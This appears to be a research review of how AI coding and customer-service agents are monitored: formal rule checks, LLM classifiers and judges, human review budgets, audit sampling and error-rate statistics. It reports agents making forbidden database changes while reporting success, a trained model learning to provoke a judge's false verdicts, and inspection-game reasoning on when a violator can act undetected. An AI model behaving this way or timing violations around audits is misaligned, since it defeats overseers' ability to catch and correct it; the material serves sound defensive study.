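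Most of auto mode's false alarms under its default instructions came from blocking file edits that the task description explicitly allowed. Adding the policy reduced these false alarms, but misses rose from 29 to 37 because the model sometimes allowed requests to hosts that were not on the permitted list. The model made these errors even though it had the list, and checking a name against a list is trivial for software. Auto mode also missed harm that happened inside a script when the command line gave no sign of it. Tether could observe what the script did because it runs a command before deciding whether to make its effects permanent.

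In 50 of Tether's 74 false alarms, the agent edited a protected system file without being asked to, often while installing software. In seven, it contacted a host that the task had not declared. In the other 17, it searched the disk and so opened secret files, which Tether treats as reading them. Sistla and colleagues consider the 57 alarms in the first two groups correct applications of the policy, and suggest that a later version could ask the user in such cases. That would leave only the 17 searches as errors, about 1% of the harmless trajectories. Some of auto mode's false alarms might also look reasonable on inspection, but the paper gives no similar count for them.

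### What the perfect score leaves out

The comparison includes only trajectories that Tether can model. The researchers excluded those they could not replay faithfully and those in which the agent ran background programs, used a database or did something else whose effects Tether does not track. They also excluded harm that depends on meaning. Tether's score of 100% is therefore evidence that its rules and tracing work within their intended range, but it does not estimate how much harm Tether would stop across either benchmark.

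Sistla and colleagues judge that 28.2% of trajectories on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena depend on meaning, so no formal monitor could handle them. They calculate that Tether could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, by forbidding background programs and database connections. That would be a severe restriction for an agent whose job involves a database, and they report no false-alarm rate for it. They also don't state explicitly which trajectories these percentages are shares of.

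Even so, the excluded cases could erase Tether's lead. Suppose that 28.2% of the harmful trajectories on MonitoringBenchHonest depend on meaning, that Tether misses all of these, and that both monitors do as well on the rest as they did in the comparison. Tether would then catch 71.8% of all the harmful trajectories. Auto mode under its default instructions would catch 62.4% (86.9% of that 71.8%), plus any it caught among the cases that depend on meaning. It would match Tether if it caught a third of those cases. On LinuxArena, 7% would be enough. The study does not report how auto mode performed on these cases.

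Tether's policy also had an advantage because its developers refined it on recorded tasks from these same benchmarks. The test therefore does not show how well the policy would work on tasks they had never seen. The developers used no information about the harmful side tasks when setting the labels and lists. Auto mode's default instructions had no such tuning, and its second version received rules in a notation designed for another program. When Yang and colleagues instead stated each task's limits in an ordinary sentence, both misses and false alarms fell sharply.

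Other work suggests that the share of cases rules can't handle is often about this large. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the written requirements in three benchmarks for agents with specific jobs, such as airline customer service, and found that software could enforce 74% of them. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on the arguments of a tool call. The remaining 26% is close to the shares in the Tether study, though it is a share of requirements rather than trajectories.

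Those three benchmarks are unusual in having precise requirements. Of 80 safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% had no stated requirements and 24% had only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", with no definition of the word. General-purpose agents often work under similarly vague expectations.

More rules do not necessarily help with the remaining cases. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a system that screens agents' actions, added a set of rules for cloud computing and tested it on new cases. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but it did not change in categories where harmful and harmless actions look the same except for their destination, scope or content. These rules matched fixed patterns in a command, whereas Tether's labels can separate some such cases by where the data came from.

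### Four checks for an airline's agent

Because Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded work, the agent could not respond when a monitor blocked it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested rule checks on a working agent, which could try something else after a refusal. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer, follows a written company policy and changes a database of bookings.

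The airline's tools carry out any correctly formed request, including a cancellation that the policy forbids. After a forbidden cancellation, the agent receives no error and may report success. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error.

They added four checks, each a short program that compares a proposed change with the database and either allows it or refuses it and gives a reason. GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, then attempted 50 tasks five times each. It succeeded in 74 of 250 attempts (29.6%) without the checks and 105 (42.0%) with them. A repeat with fifteen new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

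Blocking an action can raise the success rate. A forbidden cancellation, for example, would spoil the final state of the database, but if a check blocks it, the agent can still do the right thing. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The rise on the other 24 tasks was small enough to be chance. Part of the benefit may come from the reason given with each refusal, which the agent can use to plan its next step.

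Reddy and colleagues then compared each blocked request with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a block as right if the reference solution did not include the requested change.

| What the check asks | Blocks | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy allow this cancellation? | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Has the agent read the record it wants to change? | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Does this baggage change follow the allowance? | 42 | 2 | 40 |
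| Does the number of passengers stay the same? | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The cancellation check produced nearly all of the gain. The baggage check was wrong 95% of the time, and because it was deterministic, it would repeat each mistake whenever the same situation arose. A rule that seems reasonable therefore needs testing too.

The cancellation check helped in a task where the customer lied about the booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled the request correctly in all 16 attempts with the checks, and in at most one of 16 without them. The customer's story could mislead the agent, but the check used only the booking record. In another task, the check kept blocking a forbidden change and the agent never found a permitted alternative, so the agent failed all five attempts.

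The checks helped much less where the tools already enforced their own rules. In τ²-bench's retail part, a forbidden cancellation produces an error and changes nothing. On eight retail tasks, the success rate was 62.5% without the added checks and 57.8% with them. That difference could be chance, though a programming mistake in one check explains most of it. On another benchmark, where bad requests usually return errors, the added check blocked nothing in 200 cases.

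A stronger model, GPT-5.2, also improved with the airline checks, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test, and the uncertainty range for the gain nearly includes zero. They also wrote and tested the checks on the same 50 tasks. The choice of tasks strongly affects such results: they found a 30-point gain on eight tasks where the relevant mistakes were common, compared with 12 points on the full set.

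Writing rules by hand is slow, so *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to extract them from the policy document and ordinary software to check them before use. On the airline tasks, the share of database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. But 37% of the rules the model proposed for the airline could not have worked as written. One required the agent to verify the customer's identity before using any tool, which also blocked the tools for verifying identity. A language model would probably have applied that rule as intended, while the software would have applied it literally and stopped every conversation.

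Yu and colleagues also reduced violations in retail, from 30.8% to 6.9% of changes. Reddy and colleagues found no improvement there, but the two results are compatible because an agent can break a rule, such as one requiring the customer's confirmation, and still leave the database in the correct state.

### A judge that agreed with itself

The same benchmark can be used to test directly whether consistent verdicts are correct. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, collected 2,160 runs of airline and retail agents and scored each run in several ways after it finished. An LLM judge read the conversation and the tool calls. The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database with an answer key. A minimal rule compared only whether the task called for any change to the database with whether the agent made one.

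The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored a run twice. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of runs, and it passed 92.3% of the runs that the benchmark marked as failures. Making the judge perfectly repeatable would therefore have removed almost none of the disagreement.

To find out which automatic verdicts were right, two people labelled 120 of the runs without seeing those verdicts. In 53 runs, they concluded that the agent had either made a wrong change to the database or failed to make a necessary one. In 11 of these, the agent had made a change when it should have made none. They found nothing wrong in 55 runs. Im then gave the full conversations to judges of different strengths, with and without the company's policy.

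| Scorer | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Minimal rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, but the way Im selected them guaranteed this result. Im chose runs in which the agent made a change that the answer key did not call for and that the annotators agreed was wrong, and the rule flags every run with such a change. The rule also relies on the answer key to establish whether a change was due. A working system would have to determine that for each request, as the cancellation check of Reddy and colleagues does from the fare, the timing and the insurance.

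The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test. The rule caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. GPT-5.6 Sol caught more of the wrong decisions than the rule but also marked more of the correct runs as failures, and its overall agreement with the human labels was not significantly different from the rule's. With the policy, it caught nearly all the wrong decisions but marked 40 of the 55 correct runs as failures, so the policy mainly made it stricter.

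People also found some of these judgements hard. The two annotators initially agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy in 65% of runs, and in 74% after they had discussed the criterion. No automatic scorer did better on that question than answering "yes" every time.

LLM judges can also report violations that did not happen. In *PROBE* (2026), which trains one model to look for policy violations by another, an LLM judge reported violations in 77% of cases, while people reported them in 20%. During training, the number of changes that the judge considered unconfirmed by the user rose from 133 to 302, but a deterministic check found that none of them lacked confirmation. The model being trained had evidently learned to provoke the judge's mistakes.

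Im also tested an LLM-based monitor that reviewed changes before they took effect. Without it, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs, and the monitor did not reduce these rates significantly. In two retail runs that Im traced, the fault lay in the ordinary software that prepared the monitor's input, which cut each message to 800 characters. In one of them, the status of the customer's order came at character 950, so the monitor could not confirm it and rejected a legitimate change five times. Im did not correct the fault and repeat the experiment, so the results do not show how well the monitor would have worked with complete information.

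### What each kind costs

A simple rule check takes microseconds once someone has written the rule. Yu and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system in which a language model reviews every change, and found that it lengthened the airline simulations by 74%. In an earlier paper on *AgentTrust* (2026), rules took about two milliseconds per action, and an LLM judge took about 1.6 seconds on the actions the rules had not already blocked. Adding the judge reduced missed attacks about tenfold but raised the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 9.0% on the developers' own tests. In Im's study, each verdict cost about a quarter of a cent with GPT-4.1 mini and three cents with GPT-5.6 Sol.

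Tether is slower than a simple rule check because it traces everything a command does, and Sistla and colleagues report that the tracing noticeably slowed their experiments. For most rule systems, however, the main burden is the time people spend writing, testing and maintaining the policy.

| | Deterministic check | LLM-based monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Structured facts, such as amounts, database records, system calls and stored labels | Text, such as the user's request, the tool calls and any context the operator adds |
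| What it guarantees | The written rule holds for every action it checks, provided its inputs are correct | Nothing for a single case; tests give error rates for similar cases |
| What it tends to miss | Harm that depends on meaning, and anything the rules do not cover | Limits that nobody stated, effects that the text does not show, and some breaches of rules it has read |
| What it costs | People's time to write the rules, then very little per action unless it has to trace commands | Less preparation, but typically a second or more and up to a few cents per verdict |
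| How people repair it | Correct the faulty rule or input, then repeat the tests and proofs | Change the instructions, the context or the model, then measure both error rates again |

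## How should a limited amount of human review be spent?

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each case can read 240 in an eight-hour day. An organisation whose agents propose 100,000 actions a day has to decide which ones to review. The monitor largely determines which actions reach the reviewer, and its false alarms take up most of the reviewer's time.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 10 of the 100,000 actions are harmful and the monitor has the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode. The second column below uses the rates for both stages of the classifier together (0.4% false alarms and 17% misses), and the third uses the rates for the fast first stage alone (8.5% false alarms and 6.6% misses).

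| | Both stages | First stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged (of 99,990) | about 400 | about 8,500 |
| Harmful actions flagged (of 10) | about 8 | about 9 |
| Share of flagged cases that are harmful | 2% | 0.1% |
| Time to read them all | 14 hours | 284 hours |

Even with the lower false-alarm rate, 49 of every 50 flagged cases are harmless. The more cautious setting catches about one more harmful action, but reviewers have to read about 8,100 more cases to find it.

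The example is only an illustration, because Anthropic measured the rates of false alarms and misses on separate datasets and the figure of 10 harmful actions is an assumption.

Bayes' rule gives the general result. If *p* is the share of all actions that are harmful (the *base rate*), *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

P(harmful | flagged) = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

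When *p* is tiny, the false-alarm rate affects the harmful share of flagged cases far more than the miss rate does. Eliminating misses while keeping the false-alarm rate at 0.4% would raise that share only from 2.0% to 2.4%. Cutting false alarms tenfold without changing the miss rate would raise it to 17%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this argument to software that watches computer systems for break-ins. Its example is a hypothetical site with a couple of dozen users, where the logs record 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that caught both intrusions but had a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would also raise about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

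Axelsson thought security staff would soon learn to ignore a detector that was usually wrong, even if they had time to check every alarm. Nobody had tested this on security staff at the time, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

The same arithmetic makes the absence of a flag look more reassuring than it should. In the example, only about one unflagged action in 59,000 is harmful, but the rate among all actions is already only one in 10,000.

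### How a budget fixes the threshold

If agents propose *N* actions and people can review *B* of them, the flagged cases fit the budget when

*N* × [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*] ≤ *B*.

When harm is rare, the first term in the brackets is negligible, and the condition is roughly *f* ≤ *B*/*N*. One reviewer reading 240 of 100,000 actions can therefore handle a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.24%, which is lower than the rate at either of auto mode's settings. The operator has to raise the threshold until the reviewer can read every flagged action, and accept the monitor's miss rate at that threshold. A lower miss rate requires more reviewers, a better monitor or fewer actions that need checking.

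A fixed threshold also flags too many cases on busy days and too few on quiet ones. The operator could instead review the 240 highest-scoring cases each day, which always fills the budget exactly. But the operator can't know which cases those are until the day ends, so this method is better for reviewing actions afterward than for approving them in advance.

### Which cases to read first

The best order for reading cases follows from a result in statistics. The *likelihood ratio* of a case compares how often evidence like this appears among harmful actions with how often it appears among harmless ones:

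likelihood ratio = P(evidence | harmful) / P(evidence | harmless).

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson proved that a test limited to a given false alarm rate catches the most true cases by flagging those with the highest likelihood ratios. A case's likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed evidence if the case is a true one, divided by its probability if the case is a false alarm.

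Suppose the monitor sorts the 100,000 actions into four bands:

| Band | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 5 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Moderate evidence | 3 | 300 | 100 |
| Weak evidence | 1 | 5,000 | 2 |
| No evidence | 1 | 94,640 | 0.1 |

A reviewer with time for 240 cases should read all 55 in the top band and then 185 of the 303 in the next band. On average this finds 6.8 of the 10 harmful actions. If the monitor flags the same two bands but the reviewer takes cases in the order they arrive, the average falls to 5.4. If the monitor also flags the weak band, reading in order of arrival finds only 0.4, because thousands of weak cases are mixed in with the strong ones.

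The proof compares the ranked selection with any other selection that flags the same share of harmless actions. Once the cases that appear in both are removed, the two selections still contain equal shares of the harmless actions. Every remaining case in the ranked selection has a likelihood ratio above the cut-off, while every remaining case in the other selection has a ratio at or below it. The ranked selection therefore contains at least as many harmful actions.

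An audit budget limits the total number of cases, harmful ones included, but this does not change the order. Bayes' rule can be written as

odds that a case is harmful = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio,

so if the base rate is the same for every action, the cases with the highest ratios are also the ones most likely to be harmful. Swapping any of them for a case further down the list can only lower the expected number of harmful actions found. If some tasks go wrong more often than others, the operator should rank by the full odds.

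The ranking also treats all harms as equally severe. Neyman and Pearson discussed Laplace's question of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. They observed that the answer depends on the punishment and on how dangerous a released criminal would be. They wrote that mathematics could show how to control the two kinds of error, but the investigator had to decide how to balance them. An operator who thinks deleting a live database is a hundred times worse than deleting a test file can multiply each case's probability of harm by the severity of that harm and rank cases by the product.

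In practice, an operator has the monitor's score but doesn't know the true likelihood ratio. Ray notes that a threshold on the score is the best rule only if the score rises with the ratio. The operator can check this on past cases with known outcomes. If actions that scored 0.6 turned out to be harmful more often than those that scored 0.8, reviewers should read the 0.6 cases first. Neyman and Pearson showed that the best test against one alternative is not always the best against another, so different kinds of harm, such as accidental deletions and data leaks, may need different rankings.

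Refusing an action can also change what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems with identical scores and identical behaviour when nobody intervenes. After a refusal, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation, so a block is worth more in the first system. He also ran a small agent on 389 simulated tasks containing planted instructions, with and without a monitor that could block its actions. The strictest monitor prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another five succeeded only when it was present. A more lenient monitor prevented 29 attacks, but another 22 succeeded only when it was present. A ranking based on recordings of an unmonitored agent may therefore need revising once reviewers start to refuse actions.

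### What random audits can find

If people read only flagged cases, they never see the harmful actions the monitor missed, so it will seem to have missed none. Reading a random sample of unflagged actions can correct this, but it is a poor way to find rare harm. In the example, the monitor with both stages leaves about 99,600 actions unflagged each day, of which fewer than two are harmful. A reviewer who read 100 of these at random each day would take more than a year and a half, on average, to find a harmful one.

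Random audits are much better at revealing a large gap in what the monitor catches. Suppose an update makes the monitor miss a common type of leak, and 2% of unflagged actions are now harmful. A hundred random audits have an 87% chance of including at least one harmful action. Clean results also put a loose upper limit on the share of harmful actions. If 300 random audits find none, the operator can be about 95% confident that the share is below 1%, which would still allow nearly a thousand harmful actions a day.

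The sample need not be spread evenly. An operator might read one in ten of the 500 actions just below the threshold and one in a thousand of the rest, about 150 in all. To estimate the total number of misses, the operator counts each harmful action found in the first group as ten and each one found in the rest as a thousand. If most misses fall just below the threshold, this estimate is more precise than one from an even sample of the same size. The sample also includes actions that the monitor scored as entirely safe, where an unknown type of failure would show up.

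### Inspection as a deterrent

Audits may also prevent harm if the inspected party knows about them and adjusts its behaviour. Game theorists have studied this since the 1960s, beginning with arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide what it has done.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover. The other party sees each inspection as it happens and chooses when to break the rules. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period, which ends the game, but violations in uninspected periods go undetected.

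Take three weeks, one inspection and one intended violation, which gains the violator 1 if it succeeds and costs 1 if the inspector catches it. If the inspector always comes in week one, the violator waits until week two and gains 1 for certain. Von Stengel's solution is to inspect in week one with probability 1/4, in week two with probability 1/4 and in week three with probability 1/2. The violator then does equally well whatever the timing:

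| Violator's plan | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Violate in week one | 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 1 = 1/2 |
| Wait for week two | 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 1/2 |
| Wait for week three | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2 |

A violator who waits and sees the inspection happen can then break the rules safely, which explains the first term in the last two rows. If no inspection has happened by week three, the violator knows one is coming and behaves. The last week needs a higher probability of inspection because waiting is attractive. If the probability were 1/3 for each week, a violator who waited until week three would gain 2/3.

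The inspector does better still by announcing the random schedule in advance and committing to it. Von Stengel shows that if both sides prefer no violation to one that the inspector catches, the other party then obeys the rules until the inspections run out, after which it is free to break them. An audit budget that visibly runs out on Thursday therefore leaves Friday unprotected. Selecting each action for audit independently, say with a probability of one in a thousand, avoids this because nobody can tell when the audits are over. The reviewers' workload then varies slightly, typically between 90 and 110 cases for every 100,000 actions.

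Rare audits deter only if the penalty is large. If a violation gains *G* when it succeeds and costs *L* when an audit finds it, and the chance of an audit is *q*, the violation does not pay when

*q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

With a 1% chance of an audit, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain.

These models of deterrence describe states, taxpayers and polluters, who know the rules and weigh the consequences. It is unclear what would count as a penalty for a language model, or whether a model that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones would have information about the audits. The threat of an audit also can't deter an agent from deleting the wrong file by mistake. For now, the stronger reason to audit AI agents at random is to estimate what the monitor misses.

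In von Stengel's model, inspections also never miss a violation. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful actions they read, the chance of catching a violation falls from *q* to *q*/2, which weakens the deterrent.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct test of how well people review an agent's commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's requests as they came up. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

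The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Human review added very little to the monitor here. If either a person or auto mode could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that were hard for auto mode were probably hard for people too.

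Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They stopped about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Boredom is an obvious explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Some of the drop may be due to the kind of person who gets through 50 requests.

The study has other limits. Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had made auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if something went wrong. Anthropic does not report the testers' false-alarm rate, so the results do not show how well they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones. The 13.6% figure is best read as a measure of how people click through routine prompts in an artificial setting. It probably understates how often an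 engineer would notice a problem before changing a live system. Anthropic still recommends that people review such high-stakes changes themselves.

The 97% approval rate for single commands in ordinary use is consistent with users approving out of habit. But when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject 39%. This suggests that they read the plans, but not that they detect more danger in them, since a user may reject a plan because it takes the wrong approach. Plans come up less often than command requests, and they concern something the user has an opinion on.

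Many users have also arranged to see fewer permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically. Most of those rules covered programs such as Python that can run arbitrary code, which made them nearly as permissive as approving everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

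Anthropic also compared the harm in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode. The sessions were from May and June 2026, had been flagged by its safety systems, and came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

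This comparison is more realistic than the experiment but harder to interpret. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show the rate of harm across all sessions. A model also assigned the grades. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, and Anthropic found it at every level of severity it tested.

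### Why people miss rare things

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people who search images for something that is rarely there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which reducing the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates among professionals as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners.

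Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 29 publications, describe the usual account of these misses. People can tell a target from a distractor about as well as before, but they require more evidence before reporting a target. They may also stop searching sooner. They tend to raise fewer false alarms as they miss more targets, much as a monitor does when its threshold is raised.

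Lapses of attention may also explain why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason for missing the rare ones. Shorter shifts might help a reviewer whose attention drifts, but a reviewer who has come to expect harmless cases needs a reason to expect harmful ones.

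Many remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that shows people which parts of the image they have not looked at. Having two people search together has given mixed results.

Planting more targets did work in their own experiments. In one, 102 students looked for a letter T among L-like shapes, and the T was present in 10% of trials. When the researchers scattered 50 extra trials with a known target among 250 ordinary ones, and pointed out the target after each answer, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed very low. Further experiments indicated that the planted targets helped mainly by making targets seem more common. They helped much less with targets that looked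 different from the planted ones.

Airports test their screeners by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, then telling them that the image was a test. An organisation could likewise add known harmful actions to its reviewers' queue, provided that approving one has no effect. These actions would need to resemble the harm the organisation expects, and they would use part of the audit budget. At the ratio in Becker and colleagues' experiment, 40 of a day's 240 cases would be tests.

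Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they were told after each trial whether they had been right. Repeated confirmation that no target was present seems to teach people not to expect one. Telling reviewers each time that a flagged action was harmless might likewise make them reluctant to report harmful ones.

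All of these experiments involve looking for objects in images. Deciding whether a user authorised a command is a different task, and the size of the effect may differ. But harmful cases are at least as rare for people reviewing AI actions as targets were in the experiments. In the worked example, 2% of flagged cases are harmful at the stricter threshold and 0.1% at the looser one. Lowering the threshold therefore gives reviewers more to read and makes harmful cases a smaller share of it, which may make those cases easier to miss.

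### How the two error rates combine

A person who reviews flagged actions is one more stage after the monitor, so the miss rates combine as they do for auto mode's two stages. If *r* is the share of flagged harmful actions that the reviewer approves, then

overall miss rate = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*.

The table applies this to the 10 harmful actions, on the generous assumption that people have time to read every flagged case.

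| Flagged harmful actions that reviewers recognise | Stopped with both stages | Stopped with first stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| 70% | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 8.4 |

In this example, improving the reviewers matters much more than lowering the threshold. The looser setting stops slightly more harmful actions, but this advantage would disappear if the longer queue reduced the reviewers' recognition rate from 70% to 62%.

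The value of *r* must be estimated from flagged cases, but Anthropic's testers were answering ordinary requests. Reviewers may well pay closer attention to flagged cases, because these arrive less often and are far more likely to be harmful than routine requests. The monitor can also attach a reason, such as "this deletes a branch that somebody else created", so that the reviewer knows what to check.

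On the other hand, a reviewer who has found 49 harmless cases in a row may approve the fiftieth out of habit, as Axelsson feared. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers stopped only about one dangerous command in six. An operator can measure *r* directly by planting known harmful actions among the flagged cases and counting how many the reviewers approve. Two hundred planted cases, spread over a few weeks, would be enough to estimate *r* to within about seven percentage points.

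## How can anyone show that a monitor is good enough?

Planting known cases gives an estimate of how often reviewers fail, but any such estimate has a margin of error, as do the measured error rates of software and language models. A proof has no margin of error, but the proofs about monitors do not cover the real commands that an agent runs.

### Where the proofs end

Tether's proofs do not cover the step that translates real commands into abstract actions. Sistla and colleagues tested that step by *fuzzing* it with the randomly generated chains of file operations described earlier.

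The test can reveal a translation mistake only if the mistake changes the policy's verdict. Suppose Tether misses a copy, so that a file with sensitive contents keeps the label Public. If no rule depends on that label, the correct and faulty translations both lead to "allow". The team therefore ended each chain with an action whose verdict depends on the labels, such as uploading the last file.

Fuzzing and other tests exposed gaps in the inference, which the team closed. However, random tests only combine the ways of moving data that someone thought to include, so they cannot show that there are no others.

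A faster version of the monitor could add another gap. The prototype runs the policy in Lean, so the proofs describe the program that makes the decisions. Sistla and colleagues suggest that a busier system could use a copy written in a language such as Rust, with tests to confirm that the two versions agree. The proofs would then apply only to the Lean version, and the tests would be the only evidence that the copy behaves the same way.

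### The margin of error on a miss rate

The case for an LLM-based monitor depends on measured error rates. The classifier in auto mode missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. Anthropic says the set is small because, for each case, an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label the attempt.

The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. With *p* for the observed rate and *n* for the number of cases, the textbook version is

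*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For nine misses in 52, this gives 7% to 28%. But the formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which gives a good approximation only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They chose 100 true success rates at random and generated 200 sets of test results for each, at four sizes from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

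Bowyer and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval* for such cases. With *z* = 1.96, it is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

which gives 9% to 30% for the overeager actions. They also recommend a Bayesian method that treats all miss rates as equally likely before the test, and its answer here is almost the same.

At the top of that range, more than three times as many harmful actions get through as at the bottom. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points on either side would take about 600 cases. Even then, the interval would not account for dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because they never enter the sample.

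### What a perfect score rules out

Tether caught all 344 harmful trajectories in its comparison with auto mode. The textbook formula turns this into an interval of zero width, as if the test had established that Tether never misses. A more sensible approach is to calculate how high the miss rate could be before a perfect score became surprising. If the true miss rate is *b* and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* cases is (1 − *b*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

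*b* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

For 344 cases with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 0.9%. A monitor with that miss rate, or one harmful trajectory in 115, would still catch all 344 one time in twenty.

The same reasoning shows how large a test has to be. These are the approximate numbers of harmful cases needed to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below a given level:

| Miss rate to rule out | If the monitor misses none | If it misses one |
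|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |

The limit of 0.9% is optimistic for Tether, partly because its developers refined the policy on tasks from the same benchmarks. The cases also resemble one another. MonitoringBenchHonest has 199 harmful trajectories but only four harmful side tasks, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of harm. LinuxArena is more varied, with 81 harmful side tasks.

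A test also needs a rule for cases in which the monitor gives no answer. Sistla and colleagues counted a trajectory as allowed if Tether's tracing timed out, which is the cautious choice for measuring misses. Tracing timed out on only one harmful trajectory, which Tether had already blocked.

### Ten attempts at the same scenario

In a test that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, the company Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios on Claude Code, ten times each. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested.

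If the attempts were independent, this would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But an agent that ignores a planted instruction once will probably ignore it the next nine times too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers to one question as if they were separate questions. For results that come in groups, or *clusters*, he uses a corrected standard error:

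SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*).

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different results from the same cluster. The sum is close to zero if results within a cluster are unrelated, while each cluster counts as one observation if its results are always identical. On a reading test with about 9,600 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error.

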